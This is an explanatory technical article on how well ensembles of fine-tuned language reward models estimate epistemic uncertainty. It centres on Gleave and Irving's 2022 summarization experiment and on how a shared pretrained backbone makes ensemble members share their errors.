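# Weak epistemic uncertainty estimates from ensembles of fine-tuned language reward models

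## Reward models, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network trained to score texts, with higher scores for the texts people prefer. Developers of chatbots and summarizers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. They collect many such judgments, train a reward model on them, and use its scores to train the language model that writes the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling.

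A reward model trained on a limited number of judgments will be wrong about some texts, and it would help to know which ones. A common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure their disagreement, which is how much their predictions for the same input differ. High disagreement should mark the inputs where the prediction is likely to be wrong and where one more human judgment would help most. Ensembles have served this purpose reasonably well in other parts of machine learning, but Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that choosing judgments by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

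### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers replace the layer that outputs those predictions with a new head. The rest of the network, called the backbone, turns any text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. In the usual design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the head is one linear layer. It takes the embedding at the last token of the prompt and response, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to get the reward.

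The head starts with random weights, so its initial scores are meaningless. Developers then fine-tune the network on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The backbone already provides most of the language ability the reward model needs, so fine-tuning requires fewer comparisons. Gleave and Irving cite an early experiment in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue text in a given style. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

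To connect scores with labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response the rater chose:

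loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all comparisons. The loss is 0.105 when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5, and 2.303 at 0.1. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is one minus that probability, so a comparison already predicted at 0.99 changes the weights far less than a badly mispredicted one.

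### What a label costs

Human labels are expensive enough that teams have a reason to be selective about what they label. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Estimates of the cost per comparison vary with the work involved. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30, by dividing an earlier project's spending on crowdworkers by the number of samples it collected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a very large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, puts the figure between 10 and 70 cents, with each comparison taking a trained annotator ten seconds to five minutes. Annotating that dataset took about nine months. Gleave and Irving calculated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work.

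Language models can also do the judging, at much lower cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic comparison costs one to two cents, including both the text and the label. At equal budgets of up to 1,000 dollars, models trained on the synthetic data did at least as well as models trained on any of the human datasets. Careful selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when a team specifically wants human judgment or has a budget large enough for human data to match synthetic data.

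In active learning, a team starts with a large pool of unlabeled comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. A selection rule, or acquisition function, scores every comparison. The team sends the highest-scoring comparisons to raters, retrains the reward model on everything labeled so far, and repeats. The baseline is random selection, which takes no extra computation and yields a sample that resembles the pool. A selection rule is worth using only if it reaches the same accuracy as random selection with fewer labels, and the savings cover the cost of training and running the ensemble.

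### Lack of knowledge and noise in the labels

A reward model may give a comparison a probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. Its training data may contain nothing similar, or it may contain many similar comparisons on which raters were evenly split.

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but more data of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels. Preference labels have a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) states that labelers typically agree 60% to 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 80% of 50 comparisons between chatbot answers but only 60% of 50 comparisons between summaries.

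The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model gets as input. Henning (2026) illustrates this with a coin toss in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If nobody measures the throw, the outcome is random and no amount of data will help predict it. If the throw is measured, a model could learn the physics that determines the outcome. Preferences are similar. If one rater likes short summaries and another likes complete ones, their disagreement is noise to a reward model that receives only the text. If the input also identified the rater, the model could learn to predict much of the disagreement.

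*RewardUQ* (2026), a software framework and comparison of methods for reward-model uncertainty, explains that the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes each response has one fixed true reward and all the randomness is in the rater's choice. Under that assumption, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some researchers instead treat the reward as random too, and train a model to output both a mean and a variance for each response.

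### Two measures of disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has K members, and member k gives response A the probability pₖ. The members may be separately fine-tuned copies of one backbone, or cheaper variants made with dropout or small adapters. Write p̄ for the average of their probabilities. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance,

V = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)².

The other common measure uses entropy, which for a two-way choice is h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) at p = 0.5. Take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

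I = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ h(pₖ).

This is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much we would learn from one label, on average, about which member is right. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave the name BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, to the rule that picks the input with the highest mutual information. They wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, on average. Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate input and every possible answer. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could compute the same quantity from the predicted labels, and a comparison has only two possible labels. They applied the method to preferences, but with Gaussian processes, which are much smaller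 than language models.

A small example shows what both measures pick up. Take two comparisons and an ensemble of three.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Variance | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The comparison in the top row is the one worth having a rater label. One member is nearly sure of A and another is nearly sure of B, so the rater's answer would count against one of them. In the bottom row, all three members predict an even split, so either answer would fit all of them equally well.

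We can calculate the gain by treating the three members as equally plausible. If a rater picks A on the first comparison, the weights become 0.6 for the member at 0.9, 0.33 for the member at 0.5 and about 0.07 for the member at 0.1. The probability that a second rater would also pick A then rises from 0.5 to 0.71. On the other comparison it stays at 0.5. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this test to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, with the example of a drawing that people might call a rabbit or a duck. If one person's answer would change the model's prediction for the next person, the model lacks data; otherwise, the drawing is ambiguous.

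Least-confidence selection, an older rule that needs only one model, picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. It cannot distinguish the two rows of the table, because it uses only the average prediction, which is 0.5 in both. Houlsby and colleagues describe how, in classification generally, rules based on total uncertainty can keep selecting inputs near the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are noisy. Least-confidence selection does better when all inputs are about equally noisy, because the input with the most total uncertainty then also has the most epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving argue that human preferences between summaries do not meet this condition, because some pairs are much more closely matched than others.

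Variance and mutual information usually agree, but they can rank comparisons differently. Two members at 0.45 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.0025, as do two members at 0.01 and 0.11. The mutual information is about 0.005 nats for the first pair and 0.026 for the second, because it gives a ten-point gap more weight when one member is almost certain. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes BALD because a label can be informative about a model's parameters without improving the predictions anyone needs, and BALD doesn't consider which inputs those predictions are for.

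Both measures also depend on the ensemble being a representative sample of the reward models consistent with the data. Three copies of one mistaken model would agree perfectly. Identical predictions may mean that raters are split or that all members have the same gap in what they learned, and neither measure can distinguish these cases.

### Why raw rewards need centering

It might seem simpler to skip the probabilities and measure the spread of the rewards themselves. The Bradley-Terry loss makes that unsafe. Add any constant C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x, and the difference between two responses is unchanged:

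(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The probability and the loss also stay the same, so the comparisons don't determine the constant, and each ensemble member can end up with a different one for each prompt.

Suppose one member gives responses A and B rewards of 2 and 1, while another gives them 7 and 6. Both put the probability that A is preferred at 0.73, yet their rewards for A differ by five points. That gap comes from arbitrary offsets from training and doesn't reflect epistemic uncertainty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the median or minimum of the members' rewards is meaningless for the same reason. It adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls that sum toward zero. In the example, exact centering would give both members rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, removing the false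 disagreement. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a step that practitioners often overlook.

Preference probabilities need no centering, because a constant added to both rewards cancels in their difference. They are therefore the natural choice for selecting comparisons to label. Teams use raw rewards when they want to penalize uncertain responses during reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where each response is scored separately.

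### Calibration and disagreement

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, raters should prefer the first response in 70% of the comparisons where the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin.

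A model can have a low calibration error and still make large errors on individual comparisons. For example, if raters choose the first response 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 10% of the time on the other half, a model that outputs 0.5 for every comparison is off by 0.4 each time. It is still perfectly calibrated on this pool, because the errors cancel within the bin.

Evaluators normally compute an ensemble's calibration from its average prediction, which carries no information about the spread around it. If every member's prediction were replaced with that average, disagreement would drop to zero but the calibration error would not change. In a related result, Osband and colleagues prove that a model can predict single labels with near-optimal loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas accurate joint predictions of several labels are enough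 for near-optimal decisions. Choosing which label to collect is such a decision, because a label's value depends on what it would imply about others. Gleave and Irving's ensemble made well-calibrated average predictions, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors.

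## The 2022 summarization experiment: disagreement did no better than random selection

Adam Gleave worked on this experiment with Geoffrey Irving during an internship at DeepMind. They hoped to add the savings from active learning to those from pretraining. They knew of no earlier attempt to choose human comparisons this way for a fine-tuned language model.

### The ensemble and the data

Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of one pretrained network, a small version of DeepMind's language model Gopher. Gleave and Irving gave each copy a head with its own random weights and then fine-tuned all the layers. They also varied the training data by randomly giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability. These weights were drawn separately for each member and fixed throughout training. Each member was therefore trained on about half of the comparisons, and any two members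 shared about a quarter of the whole set. This resampling, called bootstrapping, is a standard way to make the members of an ensemble differ.

The comparisons came from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who hired people to judge short summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. There were 92,858 comparisons for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons, between summaries of news articles, tested performance on a kind of text absent from the training data.

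The labels are noisy. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time. Agreement between labelers and the project's researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%. It was lowest when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same model, and highest when the best labelers compared a model's summary with the one the post's author had written. In one hard case that Stiennon and colleagues describe, a woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress without her mother and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but gets a detail wrong, while the other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Most comparisons in the dataset have only one label, so a near-tie like this usually looks the same in the data as a clear preference.

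Gleave and Irving used models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After training on all the data, these models picked the labeler's choice in 60.7%, 61.8% and 64.8% of the Reddit test comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had reached 62% to 71% with 6.7 billion parameters, depending on which models had written the summaries.

### Choosing 4,096 comparisons

Because the labels already existed, Gleave and Irving could hide them and reveal only those a selection rule chose. They used the 417-million-parameter model. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set, scored them with the selection rule, and revealed the label of the highest-scoring one. They continued until they had 4,096 labels, then made further passes over the same comparisons in shuffled order. They ran each selection rule with five random seeds.

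Besides random selection, the experiment tested least-confidence selection, maximum-variance selection and Thompson sampling. Maximum-variance selection uses the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities. Thompson sampling picked one member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. This method comes from problems where the goal is to find a good option while still trying others, and a summary with a high predicted reward is not necessarily one that the model misjudges. Maximum variance is therefore the most direct test of disagreement.

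None of the rules did significantly better than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, on the validation comparisons and on the news summaries.

A selection rule had little room to beat random selection. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, only about 12 points below the 61.8% that the same model reached when trained on all 92,858 comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points over five seeds). Five seeds could easily miss a one-point difference, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit from selection than against a small one.

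Noise also limits what selection can achieve. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, studied least-confidence selection on 21 datasets with logistic regression, a much simpler model. It tended to save more labels on datasets where a model trained on all the data made fewer errors. They showed that, under idealized conditions, random selection needs between 1/(4E) and 1/(2E) times as many labels as least-confidence selection, where E is the error rate with unlimited data. With the summarization model's 38% error rate, the upper limit is about 1.3, so least-confidence selection would save at most a quarter of the labels. The formula does not strictly apply to a fine-tuned language model, but it gives a rough idea of the possible savings.

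Selection by disagreement is supposed to avoid comparisons that are merely noisy, but a label is still less informative when the true preference is close to even. If one ensemble member predicts 0.1 and another 0.9, a label provides 0.37 nats of information on average about which member is right, compared with only 0.02 nats if they predict 0.4 and 0.6.

### Testing the disagreement directly

Gleave and Irving considered three possible reasons for the failure. The ensemble's disagreement might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate might be good but the selection rule might use it badly, or the comparisons in the pool might all be about equally useful, in which case no rule could do much better than random selection.

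Checking the uncertainty estimate itself required knowing how wrong the ensemble was on each comparison, which a single human label cannot show. If the ensemble gives summary A a 0.7 probability of being preferred and the labeler picks B, the prediction may be wrong, or it may be right and the labeler made the less common choice.

Gleave and Irving therefore replaced the labelers with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full set of human labels. When the oracle gave summary A a 0.7 probability of being preferred to summary B, they labeled A as preferred with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data. The oracle's probabilities were the true ones by construction, so they could compare the ensemble's predictions with them directly.

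They measured error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the oracle's probability for A and p is the ensemble's, its usual form is

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose q is 0.7. If p is 0.7, the error is zero, even though the label is uncertain. If p is 0.5, the error is 0.08 nats, and if p is 0.1, it is 1.03 nats. Gleave and Irving then ranked the comparisons by this error and again by the variance of the members' probabilities, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

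The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, which was the best result. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in the error ranking. Larger models did slightly better. Bootstrapping raised the average a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Suppose we pick two comparisons at random and guess that the ensemble is more wrong about the one with more disagreement. If the two rankings are related in the way that two normally distributed quantities are, these correlations imply that the guess is right about 58% of the time with 3 members and 62% with 42, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

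Gleave and Irving concluded that the selection test failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The oracle test supports this because it involves no selection, so a bad selection rule cannot have caused the low correlation. They also pointed out that the maximum-variance rule had worked before in games and simulated robotics.

The low correlation is probably not the whole explanation, though. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because it gives only the likely size of an error, and an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and are typically three times as large on half of the comparisons as on the other half. Knowing exactly which comparisons were in which half would still give a rank correlation of only 0.51, which makes 0.36 look less bad.

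A correlation of 0.36 should also have had some effect on selection. Under the same normal assumption, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would typically have a larger error than about three quarters of the pool. Training on such comparisons still did not measurably help, which suggests that noisy labels or a uniform pool also played a part. About two thirds of the Reddit posts collected by Stiennon and colleagues concern relationships, so a random sample covers much of what there is to learn. But Stiennon and colleagues also found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training than high-confidence ones, so the comparisons were not all equally valuable. Gleave and Irving suggested estimating the best possible result by repeatedly picking whichever comparison most improved accuracy on held-out data, but left this for future work.

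Later experiments confirm that a failed selection test is weak evidence against an uncertainty estimate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes tests that selected data by the model's true epistemic error, which nobody would know in practice. On four of five image datasets, this rule gave lower accuracy than random selection over the course of labeling, although final accuracy was slightly higher on four of the five. On a task of estimating people's ages, it beat random selection for every method tested. The oracle test was therefore necessary in the 2022 experiment, because the selection test could have failed even with perfect estimates.

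The oracle may have been built on the same pretrained network as the ensemble, since that would have been the natural choice. If so, it probably shared some of that network's mistakes, and the oracle test would not count mistakes that both made as errors. The correlation could be even lower if errors were measured against people's actual preferences.

### The earlier success in games and simulated robotics

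The maximum-variance rule came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, trained the agent to get a high predicted reward, and then collected more comparisons of the agent's new behavior.

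Their ensemble consisted of three small networks, each started from random weights and trained on its own resample of the comparisons. For the simulated robots, each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the ones on which the networks' predictions varied most.

To test whether selecting pairs by disagreement helped, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. According to Gleave and Irving, selection by disagreement used labels more efficiently than random selection in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and reported that it lowered performance in some tasks.

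The two experiments differ in more than the starting weights.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Gleave and Irving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random in every layer | One pretrained network with a new random last layer |
| Labels in the comparison with random selection | Computed from the task's true score | Judgments by human labelers |
| Source of comparisons | New clips as the agent learns | Fixed pool of summaries |
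| Candidates per label | 10 | 16 |
| Result of selection by disagreement | Better in about three quarters of tasks | No significant difference |

The labels may matter as much as the starting weights. In the test against random pairs, a program labeled the clips by always preferring the one with the higher true score. The labels had no noise, so when ensemble members disagreed, a single label could show which were right. The changing supply of clips may also have helped, because an improving agent reaches situations that the reward model has never encountered, and disagreement can point to them.

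Selecting by disagreement has also failed to help networks trained from scratch. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, six of which Christiano and colleagues had also used. They found that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did not improve on random selection and slowed down training, so they chose clips at random. Their reward models were not built on a pretrained language model, so a shared backbone cannot explain this failure.

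Other results in simulated robotics have been more favorable to disagreement. Like the summarization experiment, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used a fixed pool, in this case of recorded robot behavior. On a simulated running robot, with 50 initial comparisons, selection by disagreement scored 41.6, against 34.2 for random selection. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial comparisons. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it had reliably produced the best agents in an earlier comparison of selection rules. In *LEMUR* (2026), a related rule based on entropy gave only a modest gain, and the length of the clips mattered much more than which clips people compared.

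### The shared backbone as a conjecture

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network. They described a tradeoff in which fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members close to each other. They argued that this casts doubt on the usual practice of building everything on a single large pretrained model. For estimating uncertainty, it might be better to pretrain several smaller models, or to build uncertainty into pretraining, for example with dropout.

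They also considered using more members. The correlation was still rising at 42, and they guessed that thousands might be enough. If each further doubling raised the correlation as much as those between 3 and 42 members did, an ensemble of 3,000 would reach about 0.54. With the 417-million-parameter model, that would require storing more than a trillion parameters. They proposed two substitutes that would need fewer resources. One was a hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of another network and so imitates a very large ensemble. The other was to fine-tune only the biases, which are a small fraction of a network's parameters.

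Sampling error gives a reason to doubt that the correlation would keep rising at that rate. If the predictions are normally distributed, the typical random error in a variance estimated from 3 members is as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, it is only about a fifth of the variance. Part of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.36 probably came from reducing this error, and by 42 members most of it is gone. Adding members also would not reveal a mistake that all of them make.

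Irving was more cautious about the cause than the paper had been. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 podcast interview, Filan asked him why ensembles had worked elsewhere but not here. Irving said the result was "a bit confounded by starting with the same model" but was not confident that this was the only reason. He called the paper a "partial negative result" and one of the group's first attempts at the problem. He and Gleave had spent some time working out how to define the two kinds of uncertainty, which left less time to get the method working.

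Irving also explained why a larger ensemble was unattractive at the scale of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a fifth of them would produce 14 billion new parameters, or 28 gigabytes, for each ensemble member, so an ensemble of ten would need 280 gigabytes. Irving still expected researchers to solve the problem eventually.

The experiment covered only summarization, a much narrower task than open-ended conversation, and Gleave and Irving noted that random selection might be an unusually strong baseline for it. The comparisons also came from a fixed pool, and a system that could write new pairs of summaries might produce more informative comparisons than any in the pool. The models were small, and the correlation improved somewhat with size, so larger models might do better.

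Some later evidence suggests that random selection remains hard to beat with larger models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their selection rule picked the prompts for which the model's responses varied most, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. This gave almost no improvement over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was that it kept one of the smaller models from losing general ability during training. Oh and colleagues did not use an ensemble, so their result is not direct evidence on whether a shared backbone makes ensemble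 members agree.

Selection by uncertainty can still be useful when the model starts out pretrained. *MEAL* (2022), a study of learning from a few examples, cites earlier work in which it consistently beat random selection for pretrained language models with ordinary labeled data. Melo and colleagues later attributed the 2022 failure partly to redundancy, since a rule that scores comparisons one at a time can select many that are nearly alike.

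To test their conjecture, Gleave and Irving would have needed a second ensemble, fine-tuned in the same way on the same comparisons but from separately pretrained networks. If its disagreement had predicted errors better, the shared backbone would have been the likely cause of the first ensemble's weak uncertainty estimates. They did not train one, but Eisenstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble a year later.

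## Why reward models fine-tuned from one network agree

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar for disagreement between them to reveal their mistakes. A short calculation shows how similarity hides errors and how much of an ensemble's error it can hide.

### Shared and individual errors

Take one comparison and let each member predict the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Member k's error is its prediction minus the true difference. Split that error into a part s that all members share and a part dₖ that belongs to member k alone:

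eₖ = s + dₖ.

Suppose that each part averages zero over many comparisons, and that the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to s. The shared part moves every member's prediction by the same amount, so it has no effect on the variance between them. Disagreement therefore estimates only the variance of the individual parts. The average of K members has the error

ē = s + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K)/K.

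Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by K and leaves s untouched.

Now give each member an error variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors. The shared part has variance ρ and each individual part has variance 1 − ρ, which gives

expected disagreement = 1 − ρ

expected squared error of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

The first line holds exactly if the variance formula divides by K − 1 instead of K, the usual correction for small samples.

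| Correlation between members' errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the average, 5 members | Squared error of the average, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.901 |

When errors are uncorrelated, dividing the disagreement by K gives the squared error of the average. At a correlation of 0.9, five members have a disagreement of 0.1, while their average has a squared error of 0.92. Using the square root of the disagreement as the typical error would therefore underestimate that error by a factor of three. Further down the table, disagreement falls while the error of the average rises.

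The same gap appears when uncertainty is measured by entropy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) considers labels drawn from a randomly chosen member's predictions. The expected surprise of those labels under the true probabilities is the sum of three terms: the divergence of the average prediction from the truth, the mutual information between label and member, and the members' average entropy. Suppose every member gives response A a probability of 0.8 and the true probability is 0.5. The total is 0.693 nats, of which 0.500 is entropy, 0.193 is divergence from the truth, and none is mutual information. We can compute the entropy and the mutual information from the predictions alone, but computing the divergence requires the true probabilities.

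Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the effect in an ensemble of ten small networks. They generated artificial data in which one stretch of the curve was hard to fit and almost free of noise. Regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, kept all the networks from fitting that stretch. The networks disagreed little there and overestimated the noise. They had started from different random weights, so networks can share an error without sharing a backbone.

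The ensemble also missed part of the variance. All ten members were trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflected only the randomness of training, not how predictions might change with a different sample of data. To measure both sources of variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's disagreement was smaller than the variance across all these networks. Resampling the data for each member, as Gleave and Irving did, only partly solves this, because every resample comes from the same limited collection. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

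### Wrong scale and wrong order

Low disagreement alone does not harm active learning, because a rule that selects the comparisons with the most disagreement uses only their order. If error shared by the models makes up 90% of the error variance on every comparison, disagreement is ten times too small everywhere but still ranks the comparisons correctly. A team that also needs the right scale can estimate the factor of ten from held-out labeled comparisons.

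Ranking comparisons by disagreement can give the wrong order when the shared fraction of the error variance differs between them. Suppose one pair of summaries has an individual error variance of 0.10 and a shared one of 0.10. Another pair depends on a detail that the backbone represents badly, so its individual variance is 0.05 and its shared variance is 0.90. Disagreement is twice as high on the first pair, but the squared error of a five-member average is 0.12 there and 0.91 on the second. A rule based on disagreement would therefore choose the first pair for labeling, even though the ensemble already predicts it fairly well. Multiplying the disagreements by a constant, or applying any other formula that always increases with disagreement, would not help because the order would stay the same.

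The correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 in the 2022 experiment compared rankings, so errors in scale alone could not have lowered them. Chance explains some of the shortfall, and the rest comes from errors in the ranking, which rescaling would not have fixed.

The scale of the disagreement matters more when a team subtracts a penalty for it from the reward during reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. If the disagreement is too small, the team can raise the weight of the penalty, but no weight will produce a penalty for a response on which all members make the same mistake.

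### Why adding members stops helping

Adding members improves the order at first because it reduces sampling error. For normally distributed predictions, that error is about √(2/(K − 1)) of the variance, or 71% with 5 members, 14% with 100 and under 3% with 3,000. As this error shrinks, measured disagreement settles at its true value of 1 − ρ, which still gives no information about the shared part.

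This gives a way to check Gleave and Irving's guess that thousands of members might be enough. Suppose the true disagreement varies across comparisons with a standard deviation equal to its mean. The noise from using only K members then multiplies the correlation between disagreement and the size of the error by √((K − 1)/(K + 3)), which is 0.58 for 3 members and 0.95 for 42. If 42 members reach a correlation of 0.36, an unlimited number would reach 0.36/0.95, or about 0.38. Under the same assumption, 3 members would reach 0.22, close to the reported 0.25. A standard deviation of 2.3 times the mean reproduces both reported figures and gives a limit of 0.37.

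These limits are approximate, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and Gleave and Irving reported rank correlations. They are still far below the 0.54 that comes from assuming a steady gain with each doubling. On this account, an ensemble of 42 members already has nearly all the benefit that a larger ensemble of the same kind could provide.

Similarly, for other networks, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives five as a common ensemble size and notes that adding more members brings diminishing returns.

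### How one backbone produces shared errors

The simplest case is a frozen backbone on which developers train only the heads. A linear head with weights wₖ turns the embedding z of a response into the reward wₖ · z, and its prediction for a comparison depends on

wₖ · (z_A − z_B).

If the backbone gives both responses the same embedding, every head gives them the same reward. Each ensemble member then predicts a 0.5 probability that raters prefer A, and disagreement is zero, even if nine in ten raters prefer A. For example, two summaries might differ only in a date that the embedding does not record. Adding more heads would not correct the error. When the embeddings are close but not identical, linear heads can disagree only a little. Halving the distance between the embeddings, in the same direction, cuts the variance of the reward difference across heads to a quarter. A head with several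 layers can magnify a small difference between embeddings, but it also gives identical embeddings the same reward.

Linear heads may agree even where the embeddings differ. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the Bradley-Terry loss. With a frozen backbone, the penalized loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. Heads that start from different random weights and train to completion on the same comparisons all reach that minimum, so they agree exactly on every input, including texts unlike the training data.

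Without the penalty, some of the initial randomness can survive. Each training step changes a head's weights only along the embedding differences of the comparisons in that step. If no training comparison differs in some direction, the heads keep their random starting weights in that direction and disagree about texts that differ in it. This disagreement is useful because it shows what the training data did not determine, but the usual penalty pulls those weights to zero too. Anchored ensembles, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also covers, instead pull each member toward its own random weights. Bootstrapping also preserves some differences, because the loss has a different minimum on each resample.

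Fine-tuning the whole network lets the embeddings change, so two responses that started with the same embedding can move apart. But if the changes are small, the members stay similar. Write f₀(x) for the starting network's output and Δₖ for the change that fine-tuning makes to member k's weights. For small changes,

fₖ(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · Δₖ,

where g(x) is the gradient, a list of how much the output responds to each weight. Both f₀(x) and g(x) come from the starting network, so all members have them in common. The gradient now plays the part that the embedding played for frozen backbones: if two responses have the same gradient, no member can change the difference between their rewards. The formula leaves out the random heads, which give each member a slightly different start, and it fails if fine-tuning moves the weights far.

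### Evidence that fine-tuned copies stay close together

Researchers often test whether fine-tuned copies of a network stay in the same low-loss region, or basin, by averaging the weights of two copies in varying proportions and measuring the loss at each step. The copies share a basin if the loss stays low throughout, while a sharp rise means that a barrier separates them.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran this test on image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but they did find barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both networks started from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough by itself. Pretraining seems to matter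 because it has already brought the network into a low-loss region.

The fine-tuned copies were also closer in their weights. Two copies fine-tuned on photographs were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. Each copy had moved about 165 units from the pretrained network. Two moves of that length in unrelated directions would have left the copies about 233 units apart, so fine-tuning seems to have moved them partly in the same direction. On the X-rays, the difference between fine-tuned copies and networks trained from scratch was much smaller, with distances of 200 and 255 units.

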